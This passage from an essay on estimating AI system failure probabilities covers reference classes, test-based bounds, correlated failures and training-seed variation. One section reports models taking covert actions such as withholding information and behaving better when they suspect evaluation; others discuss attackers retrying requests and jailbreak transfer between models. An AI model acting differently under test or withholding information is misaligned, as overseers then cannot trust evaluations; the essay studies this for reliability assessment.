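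*Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim, Reingold and colleagues, 2021) sets a standard for forecasts that also doesn't assume anyone can find the true probabilities. Forecasts are good enough if no test in a chosen class can distinguish the real outcomes from outcomes simulated by tossing a coin for each case, biased to match the forecast. Suppose one forecaster says that every Welsh message has a 0.01 probability of failure, while another says that 1 per cent of them are certain to fail and the rest are safe. If no available test can identify the messages that will fail, and each message arrives only once, both accounts fit the record equally well.

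More data can still reduce disagreement. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can efficiently minimise the reference class problem when people make many predictions at once, although they can't solve it for a single individual. For example, if two models give 10,000 messages failure probabilities of 0.01 and 0.05, they predict about 100 and 500 failures. If 480 of the messages fail, the first model is wrong about this group and its owners can correct it. They can't correct it this way when the disagreement is about only two messages. Nobody could find or verify a probability that had to hold up under every possible division of the data either, because data and computation are finite.

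Kim and Kang (2026), in *Machine Learning Beyond Statistical Consistency for Hybrid AI*, object to the usual proofs that a model learns a true probability. These proofs normally assume that the data are independent draws from one fixed distribution, which no finite record can establish. Kim and Kang call the proofs circular for assuming the structure that the machine is supposed to learn, but they don't deny that true probabilities exist. Their standard is very strict because it requires a guarantee about all future data, and an engineer can work with an assumption she has only partly checked.

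Engineers can run the same case again with software, which they can't do with patients or prisoners. They can send the dialysis message to a copy of the assistant 1,000 times with new seeds, and if it fails 30 times, r(x) for this message is about 0.03. They then don't need to decide whether the message is mainly a Welsh one or a medical one. This figure is as close to an individual probability as most decisions need, but it still refers to a class, that of runs of this message with these weights, settings and database contents, and it doesn't show what happened on the customer's own run.

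### How p can triple while the model stays the same

Before release, the company has no message to replay and has to rely on a forecast of what customers will send. Steve Tockey, who joined the 2015 mailing-list debate in which Littlewood defended failure probabilities for software, suggested speaking of software's reliability "under input space S" instead of just its reliability. He added that nobody could yet show that a sample of test inputs fairly represents S.

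In the original example of the three requests, suppose many students move into shared flats in September, and requests to split a bill rise from 100 a month to 500.

| Request | r(x) | August requests | August failures | September requests | September failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "What do I owe?" | 0 | 949,900 | 0 | 949,500 | 0 |
| "Why did my bill go up?" | 0.001 | 50,000 | 50 | 50,000 | 50 |
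| "Split this bill between two tenants" | 0.5 | 100 | 50 | 500 | 250 |
| Total | | 1,000,000 | 100 | 1,000,000 | 300 |

The failure probability p has tripled, from 0.0001 to 0.0003, although the weights, the settings and the requirement are the same. Only 4 requests in 10,000 moved from one type to another. Because r(x) lies between 0 and 1, a shift of that size can change p by at most 0.0004, which nobody would notice in a system that fails on a fifth of its requests. The company therefore has to know its operational profile more precisely when the failure probability is lower.

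The engineers could have calculated the new p from the old rates as soon as they counted September's requests. They couldn't have done so from 10,000 tests that matched August's traffic, because those tests would have included about one request to split a bill.

### Drift, resent requests and attackers

Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, explain that the standard theory of learning guarantees a model's accuracy only on data from the distribution that supplied its training examples. They list several ways the guarantee can lapse. For example, background conditions may change, as when the virus that causes COVID-19 mutated and many early symptoms became poor signs of infection. Unlike the students' arrival in September, this kind of change alters which answers are correct. If the company revises its refund rules but nobody updates the assistant's instructions,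 a reply that was correct in March is a failure in April. The rate r(x) then rises even though the model and the customers behave exactly as before.

A model can also change its surroundings, which Grote and colleagues call performativity. Suppose each customer who wants to split a bill resends the request, with a new seed each time, until the assistant gets it right. On average, each will send two requests, one of which fails. The 100 customers in August would then cause 100 failures instead of 50, and p would be about 0.00015. Engineers who tested the assistant on single requests would have missed this, because customers send the extra requests only after a failure.

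Attackers search for inputs on which a model fails. If one of them sends the bill-splitting request 10,000 times in a month, p rises to about 0.005, fifty times its usual value. The average is then not very useful, because it mostly reflects how many requests the attacker sent. A better figure is the probability that an attacker succeeds within a given number of attempts. If an attacker is patient and each attempt gets a new seed, even a low failure rate offers little protection. The model fails on "Why did my bill go up?" once in 1,000 attempts, so someone who sends it 1,000 times has a 63 per cent probability of seeing at least one failure.

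### Models that recognise a test

Tests can also mislead if a model behaves differently when its input looks like a test. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, published by Apollo Research and OpenAI in September 2025, reports the effects of training models not to take covert actions, such as withholding relevant information from a user. In tests, the rate of such actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be under evaluation, and the experiments gave evidence that this awareness itself reduced covert actions. Part of the fall might therefore not carry over to ordinary use.

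Suppose a model fails on 1 in 10,000 requests that it identifies as tests and 1 in 100 of the rest. If it identifies 90 per cent of tests correctly and misidentifies 5 per cent of real requests as tests, it will fail on about 0.11 per cent of tests and 0.95 per cent of real requests. Running more tests would only make the estimate of the 0.11 per cent rate more precise.

A model can respond only to its input, including its instructions and whatever its tools return. If the engineers tested it on exact copies of everything it receives in use, in the same proportions, it would fail equally often in both settings. Recognising tests is therefore a special case of a mismatch between the test inputs and q(x). This mismatch is especially bad because a small giveaway, such as an invented company name, can greatly change the failure rate, and testers who compare only the topics and lengths of requests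 would miss it.

### Whether a relative number is subjective

A frequentist such as von Mises would say that the rates in the first table are objective facts about classes of messages, and that the dialysis message has no probability of its own. In his view, a probability can be relative to a class and still be objective, just as a car's speed is objective even though it is relative to the road. Hájek's conditional probabilities are relative in the same way.

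For a single-case propensity theorist, the message has its own objective probability, relative to no class, but this is 0 or 1 if the computer is deterministic. For best-summary theorists, the record determines which classes get their own rate. A separate rate for Welsh messages makes the summary much more informative, while one for a class of two messages hardly helps. Those who accept chances at a coarser level of description say that people choose the level, but the chances at that level don't depend on their opinions.

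De Finetti's followers regard the probability as subjective whichever class is chosen. Choosing a class means judging which messages to treat as exchangeable, and two reasonable engineers can judge differently. Dawid's own approach is also personal, but he allows a limited kind of objectivity. If an engineer's forecasts have passed many checks against outcomes, other people have reason to trust her next one and to expect similar forecasts from others who have passed the same checks.

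*A Unifying Perspective*, which treats every probability as constructed, cites Strevens's remark that probabilities for gambling devices look objective because they hardly change when people learn more. Even this stability has limits, since Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device in the 1960s that predicted roulette results better than the usual odds, and used it in casinos. The probability for the dialysis message is far less stable. It rises from 0.0001 to 0.01 when the company learns that the message is in Welsh, and to 0.05 when it learns that the message is also long.

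The company's decision can depend on the choice of reference class even when it doesn't depend on the interpretation of probability. A frequentist and a follower of de Finetti will both pass this message to staff if they both rely on the record of long Welsh messages. Two frequentists will disagree about what to do if one relies on that record and the other on the record of long medical messages.

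## From test results to a risk estimate

The billing assistant passed all 10,000 of its tests, and its engineers can use that result to estimate its failure probability p in several ways. Dividing failures by tests gives 0, which is too optimistic, because an assistant that fails once in 10,000 requests would still pass all 10,000 tests more than a third of the time. More careful estimates range from 0.5 to 3 failures in 10,000, and they mean different things.

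### Three estimates from one clean run

If every test fails independently with probability p, the probability of 10,000 passes in a row is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. This gets smaller as p rises. To find a 95 per cent upper confidence bound, the engineers look for the p at which a clean run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / 10,000

After any large number n of tests without a failure, the bound is about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

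A Bayesian engineer starts with a prior, which spreads her credence over the possible values of p before the tests. Bayes's theorem turns the prior and the results into a posterior, her credences after the tests. The average of p under the posterior is her credence that the next request will fail. For a common family of priors with two settings, a and b, this average after f failures in n tests is

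(a + f) / (a + b + n)

A uniform prior treats all values of p as equally likely and sets a and b to 1, which gives an estimate of 1/10,002. The Jeffreys prior sets both to 1/2, which puts more weight on rates near 0 and 1 and gives 0.5/10,001.

| Estimate | Failures in 10,000 | What it claims | What would make it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 per cent upper confidence bound | 3 | p is no higher than this, according to a method that errs at most one time in 20 | A higher p makes the bound false. Dependent tests can make the error rate false. |
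| Posterior mean, uniform prior | 1 | Someone who began with equal credence in every rate should have this credence in a failure on the next request | A mistake in the calculation, or evidence beforehand that did not support this prior |
| Posterior mean, Jeffreys's prior | 0.5 | Someone who began with more credence in extreme rates should have this credence | The same mistakes |

Trivedi and Nord (2025) write in *On the Need to Align Intent and Implementation in Uncertainty Quantification* that a frequentist guarantee applies to the method rather than to any particular result, while a Bayesian estimate is valid if the beliefs behind it are coherent.

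The test results can't show which prior was right, and the choice matters most when nothing has failed. After 10 failures in 10,000 tests, the two priors would give similar estimates, 11 and 10.5 in 10,000.

The bound is easy to confuse with a credence. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, explain 95 per cent confidence as a better than 19-in-20 chance that the claim is true. This is harmless for someone with a uniform prior, who should have about 95 per cent credence that p is below 3 in 10,000, but it can badly mislead someone with other evidence. Suppose that 99 per cent of similar assistants fail on 4 requests in 10,000 and the rest on 1 in 100,000. After 10,000 clean tests, the credence that this assistant has the higher failure rate should still be about two thirds, although that rate is above the 95 per cent bound.

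### What the tests have to be like

Ladkin and Littlewood found the guidance on statistical evaluation in Annex D of the standard IEC 61508-7 sparse and sometimes misleading. They warn that developers like to "put in the numbers" from past operation without checking the conditions for using them. They require test inputs to be distributed exactly like future ones and testers to detect every failure. If a checker notices only half of the assistant's wrong replies, a run of 10,000 replies without a reported failure supports a bound of 6 in 10,000 instead of 3 in 10,000.

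Independence matters as much. Suppose the testers wrote 1,000 requests and reworded each of them nine times, and that the assistant always treats all ten versions of a request alike. Their 10,000 tests then provide only as much information as 1,000 would, so the bound is 3 in 1,000.

A log can also record failures in too little detail. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that can override a driverless car's plan. The monitor fails if it intervenes needlessly or allows a dangerous manoeuvre. They show that when a log counts failures without recording their type, even an assessor who tries to use it cautiously can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. The billing company's log should likewise distinguish a clumsy reply from the disclosure of a customer's address.

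### Working with part of a prior

Few engineers could defend a complete prior. They might have evidence for some belief about p, such as 50 per cent credence that it is no higher than 1 in 100,000, but none about how to spread the other 50 per cent. Conservative Bayesian inference lets them specify only the belief they can support. According to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), it considers every prior consistent with that belief and reports the result least favourable to the system.

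Write θ for the credence that p is no higher than some small rate ε. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) uses a partial belief of this form for driverless cars. If the engineers want to know how confident they can be that p is at most b after n clean tests, the least favourable prior puts θ at exactly ε and everything else just above b. The result is

lowest credence that p ≤ b = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

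Suppose the low rate, ε, is 1 in 100,000 and the bound, b, is 3 in 10,000. After 10,000 tests without a failure, engineers who began with 50 per cent credence in the low rate can be at least 95 per cent confident of the bound. For engineers who began with 10 per cent credence, that minimum is only 67 per cent.

When an assessor uses a complete prior, it can be hard to see how much the result depends on it. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, asked how many failure-free demands an assessor must observe to be 99 per cent confident that software will handle the next 46 without failure. With a uniform prior, the assessor needs 4,602. They then kept only the uniform prior's probabilities for three ranges of p and allowed any distribution within each range. The number needed rose to between about 39,000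 and 47,000, depending on where they divided the ranges. The difference comes entirely from the prior's exact shape, for which an assessor seldom has evidence.

A single failure during testing can make it impossible to show that a system meets its requirement, however many successes follow. The least favourable prior may put all the credence for the lowest range of failure rates on a rate of exactly 0, which the failure refutes, and all the credence for the next range at its upper end. Further successes then can't bring the estimated rate below that upper end, which may be too high for the requirement. With a complete uniform prior, the same assessor would need only about 4,600 more demands.

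Salako and Muhammad also point out that no prior is conservative for every purpose. The prior that gives the most pessimistic prediction for the next 46 demands may not give the most pessimistic bound on p.

### Two risks with the same average

A manager can't learn everything the tests have shown from a single figure for p. Suppose the company knows from long use that the billing assistant fails on 1 request in 10,000. It has also bought a program that reads photographs of electricity meters. The engineers are 99 per cent sure that it never fails, but give 1 per cent credence to a fault that would make it fail on 1 photograph in 100. For both systems, the probability of failure on the next demand is 0.0001.

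| | Billing assistant | Meter reader |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures in 10,000 demands | 1 | 1 |
| Probability of at least one failure | 63% | 1% |
| Standard deviation of the number of failures | 1 | 10 |
| Probability that the next demand fails, after 1,000 clean demands | 1 in 10,000 | About 4 in a billion |
| Probability that the next demand fails, after one failure | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |

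The meter reader's number of failures varies so much because it will be either 0 or close to 100. Chance variation if there is a fault contributes 0.01 × 99 to the variance, and doubt about whether there is a fault contributes 0.01 × 0.99 × 100². The total is about 100, so the standard deviation is about 10.

If the meter reader has the fault, the probability that it gets through 1,000 demands without a failure is only 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. Such a run therefore reduces the credence in a fault from 0.01 to about 0.0000004. Multiplying that by the failure rate of 0.01 gives the 4 in a billion. The billing assistant's figure doesn't change, because the engineers already knew its rate.

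The manager can budget for about one billing failure in every 10,000 requests, but he should plan to withdraw the meter-reading program as soon as it fails. This reduces the program's expected number of failures in 10,000 demands from 1 to 0.01. The same policy would probably end the billing service within 10,000 requests, and the company would learn nothing from the failure.

The philosopher Brian Skyrms called a probability resilient if it hardly changes when further evidence arrives, and proposed to explain objective propensities in terms of resilient degrees of belief. He measured resilience as 1 minus the largest change in the probability that a chosen body of evidence could cause. If that evidence is the results of earlier demands, the billing assistant's failure probability scores 1 and the meter reader's about 0.99. The scores are close only because both probabilities are small. For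 rare failures, the ratio of the new probability to the old one is more informative, since one failure multiplies the meter reader's probability by a hundred.

How resilient a probability is depends on what evidence might arrive. No number of further failure counts would change the billing assistant's failure probability of 0.0001, but learning that the next request is to split a bill would.

Someone who rejects objective chances can still distinguish the billing assistant from the meter reader, using the mixtures that de Finetti's theorem supplies. For the billing assistant, her distribution over long-run failure rates puts all its weight on 0.0001. For the meter reader, it puts 99 per cent on 0 and 1 per cent on 0.01. Every number in the table follows from these two distributions, so she can draw the contrast without saying that the billing assistant has a chance of failure while the meter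 reader's figure only expresses ignorance. The manager therefore needs the whole distribution, whether his engineers call it a distribution over chances or over long-run frequencies.

### How far testing can reach

Under the 3/n rule, demonstrating a very low failure rate takes a large number of failure-free demands. Ladkin and Littlewood calculate that a rate of 1 in 10,000 requires 30,000 of them for 95 per cent confidence and 46,000 for 99 per cent. The table extends their 95 per cent figures to lower rates and applies them to the billing assistant's traffic of a million requests a month.

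| Rate to demonstrate | Clean requests needed | Time at a million a month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | About a day |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 3 months |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 250 years |

The company could generate test requests faster than customers send them, but someone has to judge the replies. At a minute each, checking 3 million would take one person about 28 years of full-time work.

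Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, showed how poorly failure-free testing suits safety-critical software. Civil aircraft are required to have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10 per cent probability of at least one such failure. Demonstrating the rate at 95 per cent confidence would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340 years of continuous running on 1,000 copies.

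A Bayesian approach doesn't remove the problem. For someone who begins with no particular opinion about the failure rate, Littlewood and Strigini calculate that the probability of surviving a further t hours after t₀ clean hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 clean hours, the probability of another 1,000 is therefore only one half. An assessor can conclude after 1,000 clean hours that a program has an even chance of running for a million only if she was nearly that confident at the start. In one of the paper's examples, her initial credence must be 46 per cent. Ladkin and Littlewood treat this paper and another from 1993, by Ricky Butler and George Finelli, as the two standard works on the subject.

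Fixing faults as they appear helps less and less, because those that cause frequent failures tend to appear first. In Littlewood and Strigini's data for a command and control system, nearly twelve times as much testing raised the average time between failures less than fourfold. A good record with earlier products also adds little confidence. If a developer's last nine programs all met a requirement, and nothing else is known, the probability that the tenth will meet it is (9 + 1)/(9 + 2), or 91 per cent, which leaves a 9 per cent chance of failure, too high for aircraft software.

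Regulators can respond by lowering the reliability they require of the software. The original requirement for the computer system that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in an emergency was fewer than 1 failure in 10,000 demands. Littlewood (1996) recounts in *Evaluation of Software Dependability* that people doubted this could be demonstrated. A new analysis of the whole plant then found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, a level that testing can in principle confirm. Where other safeguards can't compensate for less reliable software, the regulator has to rely on evidence besides failure counts.

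### What 271 million miles can show

In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the same calculation to driverless cars. American drivers were then involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of driverless cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by that rate) to show with 95 per cent confidence that they were no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take more than 12 years to cover that distance.

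That distance is now achievable. Waymo announced in September 2026 that its robotaxis had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June. Its safety page gives the figure as 271.3 million and reports 95 per cent fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The reported difference of 55 crashes implies that Waymo's cars had about 3 such crashes, compared with 58 expected for human drivers. Treating the 58 as exact gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 85 to 99 per cent for the reduction.

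This is strong evidence about serious crashes, partly because they happen often enough to measure. It doesn't answer Kalra and Paddock's question about deaths, which Waymo's figure combines with serious injuries. At the old national rate, human driving would have led to only about 3 deaths over this distance. A single death involving the driverless fleet would raise the distance needed from 275 to about 435 million miles. Anyone who infers that deaths have also fallen by 95 per cent is assuming the cars prevent deaths and serious injuries in equal proportion.

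The comparison with human drivers also depends on which roads the cars use. According to Quartz (2026), analysts caution that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Waymo adjusts the human figures for the parts of each city where its cars drive, but can't yet adjust them for the time of day.

Waymo also says that these results are not meant to establish that its cars are safe enough. It judges that separately for each software release before deploying it. The miles driven by earlier releases are evidence that a new release is safe only if it is no worse than they were. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* treats a similar assumption, that a new setting is no more dangerous than the old one, as a belief with its own probability. The same method could make the assumption about new releases explicit, so critics could challenge it.

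### Copies that fail together

A fleet's record is also weaker evidence of its total risk if its members share faults. Suppose 1,000 companies use the same model, and each has a 1 in 1,000 probability of a serious failure tomorrow. If the failures are independent, the probability that more than ten companies fail is about 1 in 100 million. If they fail only when a bad update reaches all of them, the probability that all 1,000 fail is 1 in 1,000. The expected number of failures is 1 in both cases.

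Partial dependence matters too. If N systems each fail with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between any two of them, the variance of the number of failures is

N p (1 − p) [1 + (N − 1) ρ]

For these 1,000 companies, a correlation of only 0.01 makes the variance eleven times as large and raises the standard deviation from 1 to 3.3. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) raises the same concern about banks, where a population of agents might exceed an institution's tolerance for losses even when each agent looks acceptable by itself.

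Engineers have long hoped to avoid shared faults by using several versions of a program, each written by a different team. Littlewood and Strigini report that experiments found some benefit, but much less than independent failures would give. One reason is that some inputs are hard for every team. Suppose 1 request in 1,000 is hard, and two assistants each fail on a tenth of the hard requests and on no others. Each fails on 1 request in 10,000. If their failures were independent across all requests, both would fail on 1 request in 100 million. If their failures are independent only among the hard requests, both fail on 1 request in 100,000, which is a thousand times as often, even though neither assistant influences the other.

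Programs written by models have the same weakness. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson found that separately written programs tended to fail on the same inputs. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a repeat of that experiment. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus had coding agents write 48 versions of the original program, using 23 models and three programming languages, and many of the failures again coincided.

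Different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) looked at multiple-choice questions that two models had both answered wrongly. With three wrong answers to choose from, the models would agree a third of the time by chance, but they agreed substantially more often. The overlap was greater between models from the same developer and between more accurate models, so replacing weak models with better ones may not make their errors more diverse.

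In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. On 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one of the 15 models answered correctly, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent, less than the best single model's 90.5 per cent. Weaker models outvoting better ones could explain some of that shortfall, but the rate of shared wrong answers shows that the votes were far from independent.

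*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three older models, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. Part of any such correlation is unavoidable, since two forecasters who both give heads a probability of one half will make the same error on every toss. The human figures come from earlier research, so the gap between models and people is less certain than the models' correlation.

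Testers can separate shared mistakes from chance ones by running each model several times. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compares five runs of one model with five of another on every question. Among the pairs of runs with at least one wrong answer, it counts those in which both models give the same wrong answer. A mistake that both models make in every run adds all 25 pairs to this count, while one that a model makes in only one of its five runs adds few.

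Insurers worry about shared faults because one event could produce thousands of claims. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) lists two things that reduce the danger: providers maintain several families of models, and most developers keep a backup from another provider. A backup helps when one provider's service stops, but the studies of shared errors suggest that it protects less well against a question that misleads most models.

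Agents may also fail together because of how they interact, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* treats this as a separate category of risk.

A fleet of self-driving cars can crash far less often than human drivers and still share a fault that crash statistics miss. Waymo's cars may be an example. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened a recall query into 2,895 of them in November 2026. Waymo had already changed its software because the cars were driving past stopped school buses with flashing lights. According to the online registry The Machine Record, most of the incidents reported to NHTSA happened after the date by which Waymo said it had fully installed the fix. Waymo's original recall filing mentioned no collisions.

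### What a regulator should ask for

Suppose a regulator requires 95 per cent confidence that the billing assistant fails on at most 1 request in 10,000 before she will license it. The number of failure-free tests she should demand depends on whether she counts evidence from before the tests. The lower rows of the table use conservative Bayesian inference, with different prior credences that the failure probability p is at most 1 in 100,000.

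| What the regulator relies on | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|
| Confidence bound | 30,000 |
| Earlier credence of 90 per cent | 8,300 |
| Earlier credence of 50 per cent | 32,700 |
| Earlier credence of 10 per cent | 57,100 |

A regulator who uses only the confidence bound treats a careful developer and a careless one alike if their test results are the same. A regulator who reasons with credences can also reward good evidence about how the developer built the system, but has to decide whether a claimed credence of 90 per cent is justified, given that the developer has an obvious interest in claiming it.

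The two approaches also treat the test plan differently. Suppose a company tests 20 versions, each with a failure rate of 3 in 10,000, and submits any version that passes 10,000 tests. The probability that at least one will pass is 64 per cent. A regulator who relies on confidence bounds has to know this plan, because it changes how often the method errs. A Bayesian regulator needs only the results, but these include the failures of the other versions, which should lower her trust in the one that passed. Both regulators would be misled if the company reported only the successful run.

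A regulator who accepts only frequencies may also find it hard to interpret the 1 per cent chance that the meter reader has the fault. The program either has the fault or doesn't, so the 1 per cent can't be a frequency for that program alone. She could use the share of similar programs that turned out to have such a fault, if she and the company can agree on which programs are similar. Someone who reasons with credences can state the 1 per cent directly, but needs much the same evidence to defend it.

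The two regulators have no reason to disagree about releasing the meter reader in stages. The 2026 paper by Salako and Muhammad describes such a method for driverless cars, in which each period of safe operation justifies another limited period. If the company tries the meter reader on 1,000 photographs and stops at the first failure, it will almost certainly discover the fault if there is one, and only one meter will be misread. A small trial gives less protection against an event that hits every copy at once, so both regulators should also insist that the company can switch off all the copies.

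## Hidden faults and disasters that leave no frequency to count

The company doesn't know whether its meter reader contains the fault, or how often the program would misread a photograph if it did. The engineers estimate that a faulty program would misread 1 photograph in 100, a failure rate they could check by running a faulty copy. They also put the probability that the program has the fault at 1 per cent, though training had settled whether it does before they tested it.

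### A question that training has already settled

For Lewis, the chance that the meter reader has the fault is now 0 or 1, like the chance of heads once a coin has landed under someone's hand. Single-case propensity theorists agree. On List and Pivato's test, the 1 per cent figure is purely epistemic at any level of description detailed enough to mention the fault. But Handfield and Wilson tie chance to what people could find out by the available methods. If no such method could reveal the fault, they could still call the 1 per cent a chance, though the engineers should bet the same way whether or not it is one.

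### Software that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, showed how engineers can use the probability that a program has no faults. Their work grew out of the Sizewell B reactor, whose main shutdown system runs about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to plausibly claim that the code was free of faults. The reactor also has a hard-wired backup, simple enough that someone might claim its design is free of faults. Littlewood and Rushby call such a backup "possibly perfect", and they define a perfect program as one that never has a critical failure, however long people use it.

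Let A be the complex system and B the simple one, and suppose that either can shut the reactor down safely. Write pA for the probability that A fails on a demand and pB for the probability that B is imperfect. If B is perfect, the two together can't fail. If B is imperfect, Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst, that B fails whenever A does. And for someone who already knows pA, learning that B is imperfect is no evidence about whether A will fail on this particular demand. Therefore

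probability that both fail ≤ pA × pB

This multiplication still holds when some inputs are hard for both programs, because imperfection is a property of the whole program and doesn't vary from one input to the next.

Suppose the billing company adds a simple filter that blocks any reply containing another customer's address. If the assistant writes such a reply once in 10,000 requests, and the filter has a 1 in 100 probability of being imperfect, the probability that a request leads to a disclosure is at most 1 in a million.

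Assessors don't know pA and pB exactly, and their beliefs about the two may be linked. If the assistant fails in testing because its developers misunderstood which data are private, the filter's developers may have misunderstood too. Littlewood and Rushby set aside a credence C for faults common to both systems, and assume that with such a fault the pair always fails. If PA and PB are the assessor's average values for pA and pB, the bound becomes approximately

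C + PA × PB

They suggest 1 in 100,000 as a cautious value for C. This raises the company's bound from 1 in a million to 11 in a million. C accounts for 10 of those 11, so a better filter would hardly lower the bound.

A probability of perfection is also useful when a system must never fail. A program that fails once in 10,000 demands will almost certainly fail at least once in a million. A program with a 99 per cent probability of being perfect has at least a 99 per cent probability of handling any number of demands without failure.

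Littlewood and Rushby class the uncertainty about B as aleatory. They suggest treating B as a random draw from all the programs its developers might have written for the task, so that pB is the share of those programs that are imperfect. This share describes how the developers work, and it could have been an objective chance before they wrote B. Littlewood and Rushby say that aleatory uncertainty is irreducible, but this is harder to accept for the finished program, because one failed test would prove B imperfect. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* proposes using the operating record of earlier, similar systems as evidence. This fits the idea of a random draw, but someone has to decide which systems are similar.

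Nobody could credibly claim that a large language model is perfect, so the useful question is whether it has some particular fault.

### The same recipe can produce different models

Developers of learned systems can come close to drawing programs at random by repeating a training run with the same data, settings and procedure but a new seed. If 15 per cent of such runs produce a certain fault, one can say that the next run has a 15 per cent chance of producing it, although each finished model either has the fault or does not.

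In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) randomly reset the last layers of a small Qwen model and retrained it 80 times for each mixture of data. When 10 per cent of the mixture came from a multiple-choice exam, the models split into two groups. One group scored near zero because it never learned to answer in the required form. The other scored at least 25 per cent, about what guessing would give. With 5 per cent exam data, most models were in the failing group, and with more than 20 per cent, all 80 learned the form. The mixture therefore changed the probability that training would produce a model that had learned the form, although each trained model either had learned it or had not.

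Harmful dispositions can also vary between training runs. Some models trained to write insecure code start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, trained 12 open models on insecure code with two seeds each. Two of the models became significantly misaligned with both seeds, and three with only one. The difference between seeds is less sharp than these counts suggest, because a 70-billion-parameter Llama model became worse with both, by 0.99 points on a ten-point scale with one seed and by 2.06 with the other, though only the second result was statistically significant. Two seeds are far too few to estimate a probability for any one training recipe. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that one small model's harmfulness score after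 further training could be 0.73 or 0.82, depending on the seed.

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of these experiments, reported in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They used 25 recipes for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text, and ran each recipe three times. They then gave every model the same safety training with two different seeds, which produced 150 models. Each model answered about 3,200 requests designed to get round its refusals, 20 times per request. The table shows the average agreement between pairs of models on which requests succeeded.

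| What the two models share | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same recipe but different runs | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

The run therefore mostly determined which requests succeeded, while the overall success rate depended more on the recipe. The recipe accounted for 49 per cent of the variation in that rate between models, the run for 32 per cent and the seed of the safety training for 19 per cent. A recipe's record is thus a better guide to a new model's overall failure rate than to which requests it will fail on.

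Chang and colleagues also repeated one pretraining run with its original seed. The resulting models correlated at only 0.844 with each other and with the original, much closer to the correlation between separate runs than between models sharing one run. Small differences in how the chips calculate seem to be enough to produce a different model. The seed therefore doesn't fully specify the starting conditions, and a developer can't recreate a model's faults just by reusing it. The largest models in the experiment had a billion parameters, so the variation might be larger or smaller in today's leading systems.

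### Applying a recipe's record to one model

Suppose the company has trained 20 assistants from one recipe, and customers have found that three of them sometimes disclose addresses. The company trains another. Before anyone tests it, someone can reasonably have a credence of about 15 per cent that it has the fault, even if they think the chance is already 0 or 1.

Tests on the new model should then replace the training recipe's track record, to the extent that they could reveal the fault. Their results are inadmissible relative to the chance before training, because they are evidence of how that training run turned out. The table compares a fault that shows up in 1 test in 1,000 with one that appears only in real use, perhaps because test accounts contain invented addresses.

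| Clean tests | Credence in a fault that tests can reveal | Credence in a fault that appears only in real use |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 15% |
| 1,000 | 6% | 15% |
| 5,000 | 0.1% | 15% |

In the case shown in the last column, the engineers have learned nothing about the fault from 5,000 tests. The recipe's record is still their best evidence until they can inspect the model in another way or make the tests more realistic.

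Chang and colleagues give figures for a similar inference about single requests. When a request got past one model's refusals at least nine times in ten, it did so just as reliably for 75 per cent of models from the same pretraining run, 61 per cent from other runs of the same recipe, and 59 per cent from other recipes. Someone who knows of the weakness in one model could use these figures as starting estimates for another, then replace them after trying the request on that model 20 times.

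Few developers of large models have a record like this for their own recipe, because repeating a run takes so much computing. Chang and colleagues cite a project that trained ten models with 7 billion parameters, each of which took about 15,000 hours of chip time. A developer who trains a model only once has to estimate a rate from smaller models or other recipes, and so faces the reference class problem.

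### Failures too rare to observe

Even a fault that can show up in tests may cause failures so rarely that nobody sees one before release. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) made an early attempt to estimate how often a small model would produce a particular token on random inputs. The model always picked its most probable token, so r(x) was 0 or 1 for every input and the only randomness was in q(x).

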